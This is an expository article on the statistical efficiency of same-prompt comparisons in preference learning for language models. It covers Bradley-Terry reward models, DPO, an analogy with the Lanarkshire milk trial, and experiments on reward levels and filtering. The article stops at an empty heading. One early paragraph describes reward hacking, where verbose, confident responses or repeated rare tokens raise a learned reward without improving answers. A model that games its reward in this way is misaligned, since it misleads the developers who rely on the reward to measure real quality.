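# The statistical efficiency of matched comparisons in preference learning for language models

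## Preference data, reward models and matched designs

In preference learning, developers estimate which responses people want and train a language model to produce more of them. They use this approach because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes much of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

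In most preference data, the two answers that an annotator compares respond to the same prompt, so whatever makes that prompt easy, dull or contentious affects both alike. Experimenters in agriculture and medicine have long used the same method, which they call matching or blocking, and they have a theory of how much it helps and when it wastes effort. That theory applies more or less directly to preference data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), preference optimization "begins as a statistical design problem before it becomes an optimization problem".

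### From judgements to a trained model

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) represents each record in a preference dataset as a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂ drawn from the language model, and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. Developers usually try to draw the responses from the model in training or a close relative, because text patterns differ between models. Annotators often answer on a graded scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint, but reduced each answer to a win or loss before training. Lambert points out that the label is relative, so the chosen response need not be correct. Both responses may be wrong, in which case the label means only that one was less wrong, clearer or safer.

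Other records hold an unpaired rating, a judgement of one response alone, such as a score from 0 to 4 or a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer. Developers can turn scores into comparisons by pairing the best-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one, as the UltraFeedback team did. They can also train directly on unpaired ratings, with methods such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and direct reward optimization (DRO).

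To get from comparisons to something a computer can optimize, developers usually fit a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y), as a prediction of human preference. The rule that connects rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which sports analysts use to rank teams:

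P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference among them. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt.

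Using a tournament model here is a little odd. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons on a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes, or over 26,000 comparisons per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate reward for each response. The reward model instead computes rewards from features of the text, so a comparison under one prompt informs rewards under others.

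With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the usual name for the language model considered as a system that chooses responses. In reinforcement learning the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more probable, subject to a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (normally the policy's own starting point). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra that Lambert works through in full. If a policy π makes the best possible trade between reward and penalty, then

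r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a normalizing sum over every possible response to x. Nobody can compute that sum in practice, but it depends on the prompt alone. Put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for two responses to the same prompt and the Z terms cancel, leaving only probabilities that the two language models can supply. So DPO owes its simplicity to matched data. With two different prompts, an unknown β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain.

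The training signal is a proxy for response quality, so training can raise the learned reward without improving the responses. This is called reward hacking. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens (fragments of text) that happen to raise the score.

### What a rating contains

A matched comparison discards whatever the two responses have in common. To see how much that might be, suppose that an annotator gives response y to prompt x a rating h, and split the rating into parts:

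h(x, y) = a(x) + q(x, y) + e

The prompt effect a(x) is the part of the rating that all responses to the prompt share. The term q(x, y) is the quality of the response relative to the average response to x, so it averages zero for every prompt. The error e covers haste, mood and personal taste, and is assumed to be independent across ratings.

The prompt effect a(x) includes the difficulty of the question and how generously people score that sort of question, but it also includes the average quality of the answers, so it is not purely a nuisance term. If a language model answers every chemistry question badly, its chemistry prompts have a low a(x) because the answers are bad.

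Subtracting the rating of y₂ from the rating of y₁ for the same prompt cancels a(x) and leaves q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) plus the difference of the two errors. If the annotator picks the response with the higher private rating, and the difference of errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability of picking y₁ is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with a(x) + q(x, y) as the reward. Sun and colleagues derive the formula in essentially this way, treating the errors as annotators' biases. Normally distributed errors lead instead to the closely related Thurstone model.

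The size of the prompt effect relative to everything else gives the between-prompt share:

ρ = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(q) + Var(e))

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation because it equals the correlation between the ratings of two responses drawn at random for the same prompt. Those ratings share only a(x), so their covariance is Var(a). When ρ = 0, all prompts have the same average rating, and when ρ = 1, all responses to a given prompt have the same rating.

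Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, report a variance share ρ of 0.26 for the validation part of HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. Their sample has 378 prompts with four responses each and one annotator's rating per response. For the later HelpSteer2 they report a share near zero, so ρ depends on the dataset, and someone planning a new one cannot safely reuse an earlier value. The other 74% of the variance in HelpSteer combines real differences between responses with error, and separating the two would require repeat ratings of the same response.

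### The Lanarkshire milk experiment

Blocking means sorting an experiment's subjects into groups of similar members and comparing treatments within each group. Groups of two are called matched pairs. William Sealy Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", made a classic argument for matched pairs when he criticized a very large trial of school milk.

In the spring of 1930, investigators in Lanarkshire, Scotland, enrolled about 20,000 children in 67 schools. For four months, 5,000 children received three-quarters of a pint of raw milk a day, another 5,000 received the same amount of pasteurized milk, and 10,000 served as controls. In *The Lanarkshire Milk Experiment*, Student (1931) admired how the study was organized but doubted most of the conclusions drawn from it.

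Head teachers had picked the groups by ballot or alphabetically, then substituted other children where a group seemed to have too many who were well-fed or ill-nourished. Student suspected that sympathy had influenced the substitutions and that poorer children had ended up with the milk. The controls started ahead by about three months' growth in weight and four months' growth in height. Staff also weighed the children in indoor clothes in both February and June, so a child who changed from heavy winter clothes to lighter summer ones seemed to lose weight. The milk drinkers' advantage over the controls was 8 to 10% of the gain in height but 30 to 45% of the gain in weight, and Student thought the weight figures wholly unreliable.

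The comparison between raw and pasteurized milk was also flawed, because each school served only one kind. Any difference between the two sets of schools therefore affected the estimated difference between the milks. The analysts also pooled the controls from all the schools, so they no longer compared children with controls at their own school. Senn (2022), in *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*, describes the trial as an incomplete block design, one in which no block contains every treatment. He argues that pooling would almost certainly have added variance even if the investigators had assigned milk to schools by lot. Because they had not, pooling also risked bias, which the large sample (18,214 children in the published tables) could not remove.

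Student proposed two changes to the design. For another trial on the same scale, teachers should pair children of the same sex and age group who were alike in height, weight and physical condition, then toss a coin to decide which child in each pair would drink milk. The analysis would use the difference in growth within each pair. To compare raw with pasteurized milk, he suggested using twins, and he expected 200 to 300 pairs to be available. About 50 of 200 pairs would be identical, and he wrote that those 50 would give more reliable results than the 20,000 children had. The original trial cost about £7,500, and he estimated that the twin study would cost 1 to 2% of that, or £75 to £150.

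Student showed no calculation. A later essay, *The Power of Twins*, gives one for a slightly different question, the effect of milk against no milk on the height of boys aged five to seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.083 inches, a study would need about 143 pairs of identical twins or about 11,100 unrelated children. This supports Student's general claim, if not his figure of 50, but it probably overstates the advantage of twins. The calculation treats the spread of children's heights as noise. The trial measured growth from each child's own starting height, which already removed much of the difference between tall and short children and left less for pairing to remove.

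Pairing after the fact can also exclude subjects who have no close match. Elderton (1933), in a paper with the same title as Student's, used the original record cards to match milk drinkers to controls of the same sex and height, with ages within a month and weights within eight ounces. For raw milk against controls, she obtained only 337 pairs of boys and 336 of girls. The milk drinkers in these pairs still grew about a tenth of an inch more than the controls. But the shortest and tallest children had been left out because they had no matches, and Elderton warned that her conclusions applied only to children of average build.

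Student's design carries over to preference data fairly directly. The pair of twins corresponds to the prompt, and the treatments correspond to the responses, or to two kinds of response, such as long and short. Growth corresponds to the rating, and the heredity and household that twins share correspond to a(x). If anything, the match is closer than between twins, since both responses answer the same prompt. Serving raw milk in some schools and pasteurized in others is like collecting long responses on one set of prompts and short responses on another.

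Random assignment is harder to carry over to preference data. In Student's twin design, a coin toss decided which twin drank which milk, so only chance connected the milk to the child. Response length is not randomly assigned, so the longer of two responses may also be more accurate. Fixing the prompt does not separate the effects of length and accuracy when the two are correlated.

### Three designs on one set of ratings

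This example uses invented numbers to compare the available designs. There is an easy prompt and a hard one, and there are two kinds of response, A with a worked example and B without. On both prompts, the true quality of A is one point higher than that of B.

| Prompt | Response | Prompt effect a(x) | Quality within prompt | Error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 4 |
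| Easy | B | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 3 |
| Hard | A | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2 |
| Hard | B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A developer sees only the last column. The prompt effects here are larger than in most of the data described above. Variances of 1 for the prompt, 0.25 for quality and 0.25 for error would give ρ ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.26 in HelpSteer.

**Matched comparisons** pair ratings given on the same prompt. A wins by 1 point on the easy prompt (4 to 3) and by 2 points on the hard one (2 to 0), and the excess over the true gap is error. The developer cannot learn from these differences how the prompts compare, because adding two points to both ratings on the hard prompt would leave the differences unchanged.

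**Cross-prompt comparisons** compare responses to different prompts. Suppose annotators judge them by the same ratings. A on the hard prompt loses to B on the easy one, 2 against 3, because the two-point difference in prompt effects outweighs A's real advantage. A on the easy prompt beats B on the hard one by 4 points. The average of −1 and +4 is 1.5, the same as the matched average, because A and B each appear once on each prompt and the prompt effects balance out. The individual gaps are much further from A's real advantage, but they carry information about a(x), which matched comparisons lack. Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry mathematics allows cross-prompt comparisons, because a reward model can score any two prompt-response pairs.

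With **unpaired ratings**, annotators judge each response by itself. With all four scores, A averages 3 and B averages 1.5, so the gap is again 1.5. If the data contain only B on the easy prompt and A on the hard one, B looks better by a point. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can lose even more. If annotators give a thumbs-up to anything they would rate 3 or higher, both responses to the easy prompt get a thumbs-up and both responses to the hard prompt get a thumbs-down, so the labels contain no information about whether A is better than B.

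## Deciding what the reward must compare

Matched comparisons cancel the prompt effect a(x), and whether that matters depends on how the developer will use the reward. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires only the differences in reward among those answers. Building a training set from the best 30% of a large pool of answers to different prompts also requires rewards that are comparable between prompts, because the developer has to know whether a mediocre answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another. The developer therefore needs to decide how to use the reward before considering cost or sample size.

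A use of the reward requires comparisons across prompts if its decisions can change when we add a number c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, with a different number for each prompt. The ranking of responses to one prompt stays the same. So does a comparison of two language models on the same prompts, because both averages move by the same amount. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out two common operations whose decisions can change: keeping the top fraction of a pool that spans many prompts, and accepting every response above a single threshold.

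Routing means sending each request to one of several language models, and whether c(x) affects the choice depends on the router's design. Some routers predict the reward each model would earn on the request and pick the model with the highest prediction. Every prediction contains the same c(x), so it cancels in the comparison. Other routers try a cheap model first and call an expensive one only if the cheap model's answer scores below a fixed number. In that design, c(x) affects which requests go to the expensive model.

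### Why matched comparisons leave the level free

The Bradley-Terry loss on a matched pair depends only on the gap between the chosen response's reward, r(x, y_c), and the rejected one's, r(x, y_r). Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt alone. Then

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + c(x) − r(x, y_r) − c(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

The two reward functions have the same loss on every matched pair, so no amount of matched data can distinguish them. On a cross-prompt comparison, the reward gap would differ between them by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so cross-prompt labels do carry information about c.

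A regression loss on ratings behaves differently. Take n responses to one prompt, with rewards r_j, ratings h_j and errors e_j = r_j − h_j, and write r̄, h̄ and ē for the averages. The mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Adding c(x) to every reward shifts each e_j and their mean ē equally, so the spread of the errors around ē does not change. The squared gap between mean reward and mean rating becomes (r̄ + c(x) − h̄)², which is smallest when c(x) = h̄ − r̄. Regression therefore pulls the mean reward for each prompt towards the prompt's mean rating, while the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the mean reward.

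A reward model can match the rating gaps within each prompt and still select worse responses across prompts. The four invented ratings from the previous section were 4 and 3 on the easy prompt, and 2 and 0 on the hard one. Suppose a reward model gives the easy responses +0.5 and −0.5 and the hard ones +1 and −1, which reproduces both gaps. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.22. Adding 3.5 to the easy scores and 1 to the hard ones reproduces the ratings themselves. The Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.22, while the mean squared error falls from 6.6 to zero. If we keep the two highest-scoring responses out of the four, the original scores select one from each prompt, with an average rating of 3. The shifted scores select both easy responses, with an average rating of 3.5.

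### The same cancellation in DPO

The cancellation in direct preference optimization has the same source. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that makes the best trade between reward and drift from the reference model:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Adding a function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward r does not change the policy, because the numerator and every term of Z(x) gain the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy. In principle, then, policy training does not need the reward level that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt.

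Adding a function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward adds the same amount to β log Z(x), the term that cancels when DPO compares two responses to one prompt. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) conclude more generally in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that matched comparisons identify the reward only up to an additive term that depends on the prompt.

Some developers reuse a trained DPO policy as a scorer, with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the implicit reward. This score has a definite level on each prompt, but that level comes from probabilities having to sum to one. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the implicit reward equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The reference model's responses therefore score low on average on prompts where training changed the policy a lot, regardless of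 their quality. Filtering a mixed pool by this score would partly sort prompts by how much training changed the policy.

### The levels that reward models have anyway

The proof shows that matched data do not determine c(x), but c(x) need not be random. A reward model is a single network that computes every score from text, so what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested how regular the levels are. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models, and scored them with three reward models trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. They then fitted a linear model on half the prompts to predict the average reward from a numerical summary of the prompt, and tested it on the other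 half.

The predictions explained 46 to 59% of the variance in average reward for one reward model, 29 to 45% for a second and 22 to 44% for a third. Part of this explained variance comes from differences between the four categories. Within mathematics, the predictions for the second and third models often explained almost none of the variance and were sometimes worse than guessing the mean. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that training on many prompts with few responses each may push a network towards one common scale, but they call this speculation.

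They used the predictions for routing, and the router beat the strategy of sending everything to one model. This is little evidence about levels, because the router picks the model with the highest predicted reward after a charge for cost, and c(x) is the same for every model. Errors in predicting c(x) don't affect the choice either if every model's predictor uses the same training prompts. Their fitting method is linear in its targets, so a shared c(x) then adds the same amount to each prediction. Their figures also measure agreement with the reward model's averages, so a level could be perfectly predictable from the prompt and still be unrelated to how people rate the answers.

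### Selecting the best 30% of a pool

*Poolwise* supplies the missing comparison with human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pool responses to many prompts, keep the 30% with the highest scores, and report the average human rating of that set, with accuracy on same-prompt pairs reported separately. On the HelpSteer validation data, they keep 454 of 1,512 responses, rated from 0 to 4. A random 454 would average 2.83, and the 454 highest-rated responses would average 3.73.

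Removing the levels from released reward models made their selections worse, which suggests that the levels are not just noise. The experiment removed them by centering, which subtracts from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models. Centering does not change how responses to the same prompt are ranked. Six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters selected sets averaging 3.20 to 3.33 before centering, and all six did worse afterward, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The loss appeared at every retention rate from 10 to 70%.

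For the worst-affected model, centering replaced half of the retained responses. The replacements had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the responses they replaced, so the average for the whole set fell by half the difference, or 0.33 points. It fell because HelpSteer's prompts differ in average rating, and centering shifted the selection from prompts with well-rated answers to prompts with poorly rated ones. The average fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on preference pairs and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. The reward levels of the models trained on pairs therefore held useful information, even though the loss function had never fixed those levels.

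Results on two other datasets mostly agree. On an instruction-following test with automatic checks, centering lowered the pass rate of retained responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, scored by how much of the key content they include, centering clearly worsened results for four models and made little difference for the other two.

But whether centering is a mistake depends on the purpose. Raw scores favour prompts that language models already answer well. A developer who wants the best available answer to each of many difficult questions may prefer to rank within prompts and accept a lower average rating.

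### Training with and without the prompt means

The centering result concerns reward models that have already been trained. To test whether supervising the level during training improves selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models from Qwen3 base models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. All versions shared the loss on errors within a prompt but differed in how they treated the squared gap between a prompt's mean reward and its mean rating. The correct-mean version kept this term, the permuted-mean version shuffled the mean ratings so that each prompt had another prompt's target, and the omitted-mean version dropped the term. Each version had five training runs with matched random seeds, and the test used 1,123 new prompts.

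| Model size | Treatment of prompt means | Accuracy on same-prompt pairs | Average rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7B | Permuted | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7B | Omitted | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6B | Correct | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6B | Permuted | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6B | Omitted | 0.742 | 3.202 |

At both model sizes, the omitted-mean version was the most accurate on same-prompt pairs but selected a lower-rated set than the correct-mean version. At 1.7B, its set was rated 0.118 points lower (adjusted 95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and the rating was lower in all five pairs of runs. A developer who chose between these models by same-prompt accuracy, the usual benchmark, would have picked the worse one for filtering.

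The omitted-mean model did worse, but it still achieved about three-quarters of the correct-mean model's improvement over random selection, which gives 2.85 on the same test pool. Some of its improvement comes from picking the better answers within each prompt, and some presumably comes from the network inferring levels it was not given.

A companion experiment used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and included a Bradley-Terry version. When the 1.7B models filtered the HelpSteer validation pool, the set selected by the correct-mean model rated 0.18 points higher than the set selected by the Bradley-Terry model. When the same two models picked the best of four answers to each prompt, the difference was 0.016 points, with an interval that included zero. The models differed in more than their treatment of means, so this comparison isolates the effect of that treatment less well than the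 one in the table. Still, the invariance proof would suggest a smaller difference in the best-of-four test, because c(x) cancels when the answers share a prompt.

These results are limited because one annotator rated each HelpSteer response and the released-model results rest on 378 prompts. The cost of centering also depends on which model writes the reference responses. More important for a developer, these experiments do not establish that better selection produces a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a 1.7B model on data selected by raw scores and again on data selected by centered scores, and two automated judges preferred neither result. The fine-tuned models beat their starting point in only 50 to 51% of comparisons, so the training had barely changed the answers and the test could hardly have found a difference. The test also did not include the reward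 models trained on prompt means.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

*Poolwise* changed the loss but kept the ratings fixed. A developer usually has to choose instead between asking annotators for ratings and asking for preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same prompts and responses. Annotators scored each of two responses on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

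The comparison used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model and RewardBench, a public set of same-prompt pairs, as the test. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and one that multiplied the loss on each pair by the stated strength of preference scored 92.7. Combining ratings and preferences gave better results. Training the regression model further with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss raised its score to 93.7, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised it to 94.1.

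The differences of a few tenths deserve little weight, because Wang and colleagues picked the reported checkpoint of each model by its RewardBench score. The two datasets were also imperfectly matched, because the researchers left disputed and tied pairs out of the preference data. It still seems reasonably safe to conclude that ratings and preferences train about equally good same-prompt rankers. Preferences do add some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. When the researchers derived the pairs from ratings instead of using the stated preferences, the combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.9.

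RewardBench cannot measure a difference in levels, however, because it contains only same-prompt pairs. Weighting the loss by preference strength does not determine the levels, since the loss still depends only on the gap between two rewards. The regression model's raw scores typically stayed within the 0 to 4 range of its training data, while the best Bradley-Terry model's raw scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that the Bradley-Terry model scored at −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected.

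Wang and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry scores support filtering only among responses to the same prompt. They are right that training guarantees no more than this, but the conclusion is too strong as a prediction, because all three preference-trained models in the *Poolwise* centering test selected well above chance across prompts. Score differences between prompts are a by-product of training that might be useful, and it is sensible to check them against ratings before relying on them.

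Wang and colleagues prefer the Bradley-Terry model for policy training. Their most successful method sampled four responses per prompt and subtracted the average of the other three rewards from each reward. This cancels the prompt-specific level c(x), so it adds no noise to the updates.

### Thresholds need an anchor

Unlike a top-30% rule, a fixed threshold depends on the absolute level of the scores. Adding 5 to every score in the pool leaves the top 30% unchanged but can let more responses past the threshold. Cross-prompt comparisons can in principle determine the levels of prompts relative to one another, provided that the comparisons link all the prompts together. They cannot determine the constant common to all prompts, because it cancels from every comparison, but ratings on a defined scale can.

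Even with a reasonable scale, a threshold set on one dataset may not suit another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set cut-offs that kept 30% of one half of the HelpSteer validation prompts. The same cut-offs kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but 46 to 60% of HelpSteer2 responses for five of the six reward models. The higher share could mean that HelpSteer2 contains better answers, but the proportion of retained responses that people had rated below 2 also rose, from at most about 3% on the original half to between 3 and 9% on HelpSteer2. A developer should therefore recheck a threshold with new ratings whenever the mix of prompts changes.

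In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without paired comparisons. They wanted one score threshold to work for all queries. A language model read users' follow-up messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations and sorted them by satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit approval, which produced 186,000 labels. They then trained the reward model by ordinal regression to predict the probability that the label exceeds each step of the scale. On 948 held-out conversations, the model was better than several preference-trained reward models at scoring satisfactory answers above unsatisfactory ones from other conversations.

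That test favoured the new model, because the training and test labels came from nearly the same automated procedure. The larger *WildReward* model did not stand out in an outside check, when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran it on the HelpSteer pool. Its selected 30% averaged 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the other six. Unpaired labels may well fix the reward's level, but that level depends on what the labels measure, and user satisfaction differs from an annotator's helpfulness rating.

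### Checking the wrong comparison

The opposite mistake is to validate a scorer across prompts and then use it to choose among responses to the same prompt. For example, in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference quality scores supplied with the data, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the top-scored response for each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

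Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from agreement about prompts. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. Covariance, like squared error, splits into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the within-prompt part contributes √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06 of the 0.47. Even a perfect correlation within prompts would have contributed only 0.22.

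Landesberg found that a judge was much better at choosing between two responses to the same prompt when it compared them directly than when it scored each one alone. On 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied 60% of the time and direct comparisons 4%. Scoring separately achieved 21% of the possible improvement, and comparing directly achieved 61%. The pairs included 500 deliberately easy ones, which inflates both figures, and the advantage of direct comparison was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four responses.

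The table below matches common uses to data, on the assumption that one reward model scores every response.

| Use of the reward | Does adding c(x) change the result? | Suitable data | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several answers to one prompt | No | Matched comparisons | Accuracy and ties within prompts |
| Train a policy on a fixed set of prompts | Not the best policy | Matched comparisons | Quality of the trained policy's answers |
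| Pick the best model for one request | No | Scores for all candidate models on the same prompts | Quality of the chosen model's answers |
| Compare two models' average rewards | Only if their prompts differ | Responses from both models to the same prompts | Agreement with human comparisons |
| Keep the top fraction of a mixed pool | Yes | Ratings with each prompt's mean intact, or cross-prompt comparisons that link the prompts | Average rating of the retained set |
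| Accept responses, or call a stronger model, at a fixed threshold | Yes | Ratings on a defined scale, from prompts like those in use | Share accepted and share rated poor, for each new mix of prompts |

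## Calculating the variance that pairing removes

A developer who wants to rank several answers to one prompt can collect matched comparisons or unpaired ratings. The choice depends partly on precision, meaning how much an estimate would vary if the developer repeated the study with new prompts and annotators. Pairing removes the prompt effect a(x) from that variation. How much this helps depends on the size of a(x) in the labels and on how the two responses in each pair differ.

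### Comparing two kinds of response

Suppose a developer wants to know how much higher people rate answers with a worked example (A) than answers without one (B). In the matched design, annotators rate one A answer and one B answer to each of P prompts. In the unmatched design, they also give 2P ratings, but each answer is to a different prompt. Both designs estimate the advantage of A as the mean A rating minus the mean B rating.

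Let σ² be the variance of ratings among answers of one kind, and let ρ be the between-prompt share of that variance. In the unmatched design all the ratings are independent, so each mean has variance σ²/P and the difference between the means has variance

2σ²/P

In the matched design a(x) cancels. The remainder of each rating has variance σ²(1 − ρ), a difference of two has twice that, and averaging over P prompts gives

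2σ²(1 − ρ)/P

The relative efficiency, unmatched variance divided by matched variance, is therefore 1/(1 − ρ). The unmatched design would need that many times as many ratings for the same precision.

In the HelpSteer validation data, ρ is 0.26. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the variance between prompts at 0.22 squared rating points. Together, these imply a σ² of about 0.85. With 500 prompts, the matched estimate of A's advantage would have a standard error of 0.050 points on the 0 to 4 scale. The unmatched estimate, from the same 1,000 ratings, would have a standard error of 0.058 and would need about 1,350 ratings to reach 0.050.

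The derivation assumes that A and B have equal variances and that the advantage does not depend on the prompt. *Variance identification and efficiency analysis in randomized experiments under the matched-pair design* (Imai, 2008) drops both assumptions. When the experimenter samples units at random for the unmatched design and pairs at random for the matched design, the unmatched variance exceeds the matched variance by 2/P times the covariance between the treated and untreated outcomes in a pair. With equal variances, that covariance is ρσ², which gives the formula above. If a high rating for one response tends to go with a low rating for the other, the covariance is negative and the matched design is less precise.

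### The share in real ratings and scores

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the between-prompt share for several kinds of rating and for the scores of released models. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the formula to their figures.

| Labels | Between-prompt share ρ | Relative efficiency 1/(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness (validation) | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| HelpSteer, verbosity (training) | 0.46 | 1.9 |
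| HelpSteer, complexity (training) | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness (validation) | about 0 | 1.0 |
| HelpSteer2, complexity (training) | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| Reddit vote counts, on a log scale | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Six reward models scoring HelpSteer2 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Eighteen reward models and judges scoring HelpSteer | 0.45 to 0.65 | 1.8 to 2.9 |

The gain from pairing varies a great deal with the attribute that annotators rate. A prompt largely determines how complex a sensible answer will be, so pairing removes most of the variance in complexity ratings. It removes much less from helpfulness ratings, even when the same annotators rate the same responses. In HelpSteer's validation set, the 95% interval for the share of helpfulness variance that pairing removes runs from 0.20 to 0.33, so the relative efficiency could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.5.

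HelpSteer2's share of about zero is harder to explain, because some prompts are surely harder to answer well than others. The two datasets differed in their responses, annotators and rating procedures, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate the effects of these differences. One possible cause is that annotators rated HelpSteer's responses independently but HelpSteer2's in sequence. An annotator who has just rated one answer may rate the next relative to it, which would remove a(x) from the ratings before they are subtracted. The correlation between the two helpfulness ratings of a HelpSteer2 prompt was −0.08, about what a mild tendency to contrast answers would produce. At that correlation the relative efficiency is 1/1.08, or 0.93, so pairing would lose a little precision.

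The shares for reward models matter to a developer who labels data with them, for example to measure how much a change of style raises the average score. They are a poor guide to the gain from pairing when humans do the labelling. On HelpSteer2, the six reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64, while the human share was near zero. This is partly because the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain c(x), and different choices of c(x) give shares anywhere from 0 to almost 1.

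A developer can measure the gain from pairing in a pilot study with matched ratings. *Geographic pair matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* describes a simple method of calculating the variance of the estimated difference twice, once using the pairs and once ignoring them. The second result estimates the variance of an unmatched design, and the ratio of the two is the relative efficiency.

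### Why the noise belongs in the share

Some of the variance in ratings comes from annotator error, e. A common correction divides HelpSteer's observed share by the reliability of a single rating, which gives the share that error-free ratings would have. HelpSteer has no repeat ratings, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used several reliability estimates from HelpSteer2. The corrected share was between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the estimate.

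Putting these corrected shares into the formula would overstate the gain, giving relative efficiencies of 1.5 to 2.2. Two annotators' errors are independent, so they do not cancel when the developer subtracts one rating from the other. The errors add the same amount to the variance of both designs, which moves the ratio of the variances towards 1. For labels as noisy as HelpSteer's, the observed share of 0.26 already accounts for this error and gives a gain of 1.35.

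The gain does rise if the developer reduces the noise. With k independent ratings averaged for every response, the share becomes

ρ_k = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(q) + Var(e)/k)

If HelpSteer's ratings had a reliability of 0.62, one of the borrowed estimates, 38% of their variance would be error and 36% would be real differences between answers to the same prompt. Averaging three ratings per response would then raise the share of variance that pairing removes from 0.26 to 0.35, and the relative efficiency from 1.35 to 1.53. The relative efficiency could not exceed 1.72 even with unlimited ratings per response, because the sampled answers would still differ in quality.

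### Whether a different grouping could do better

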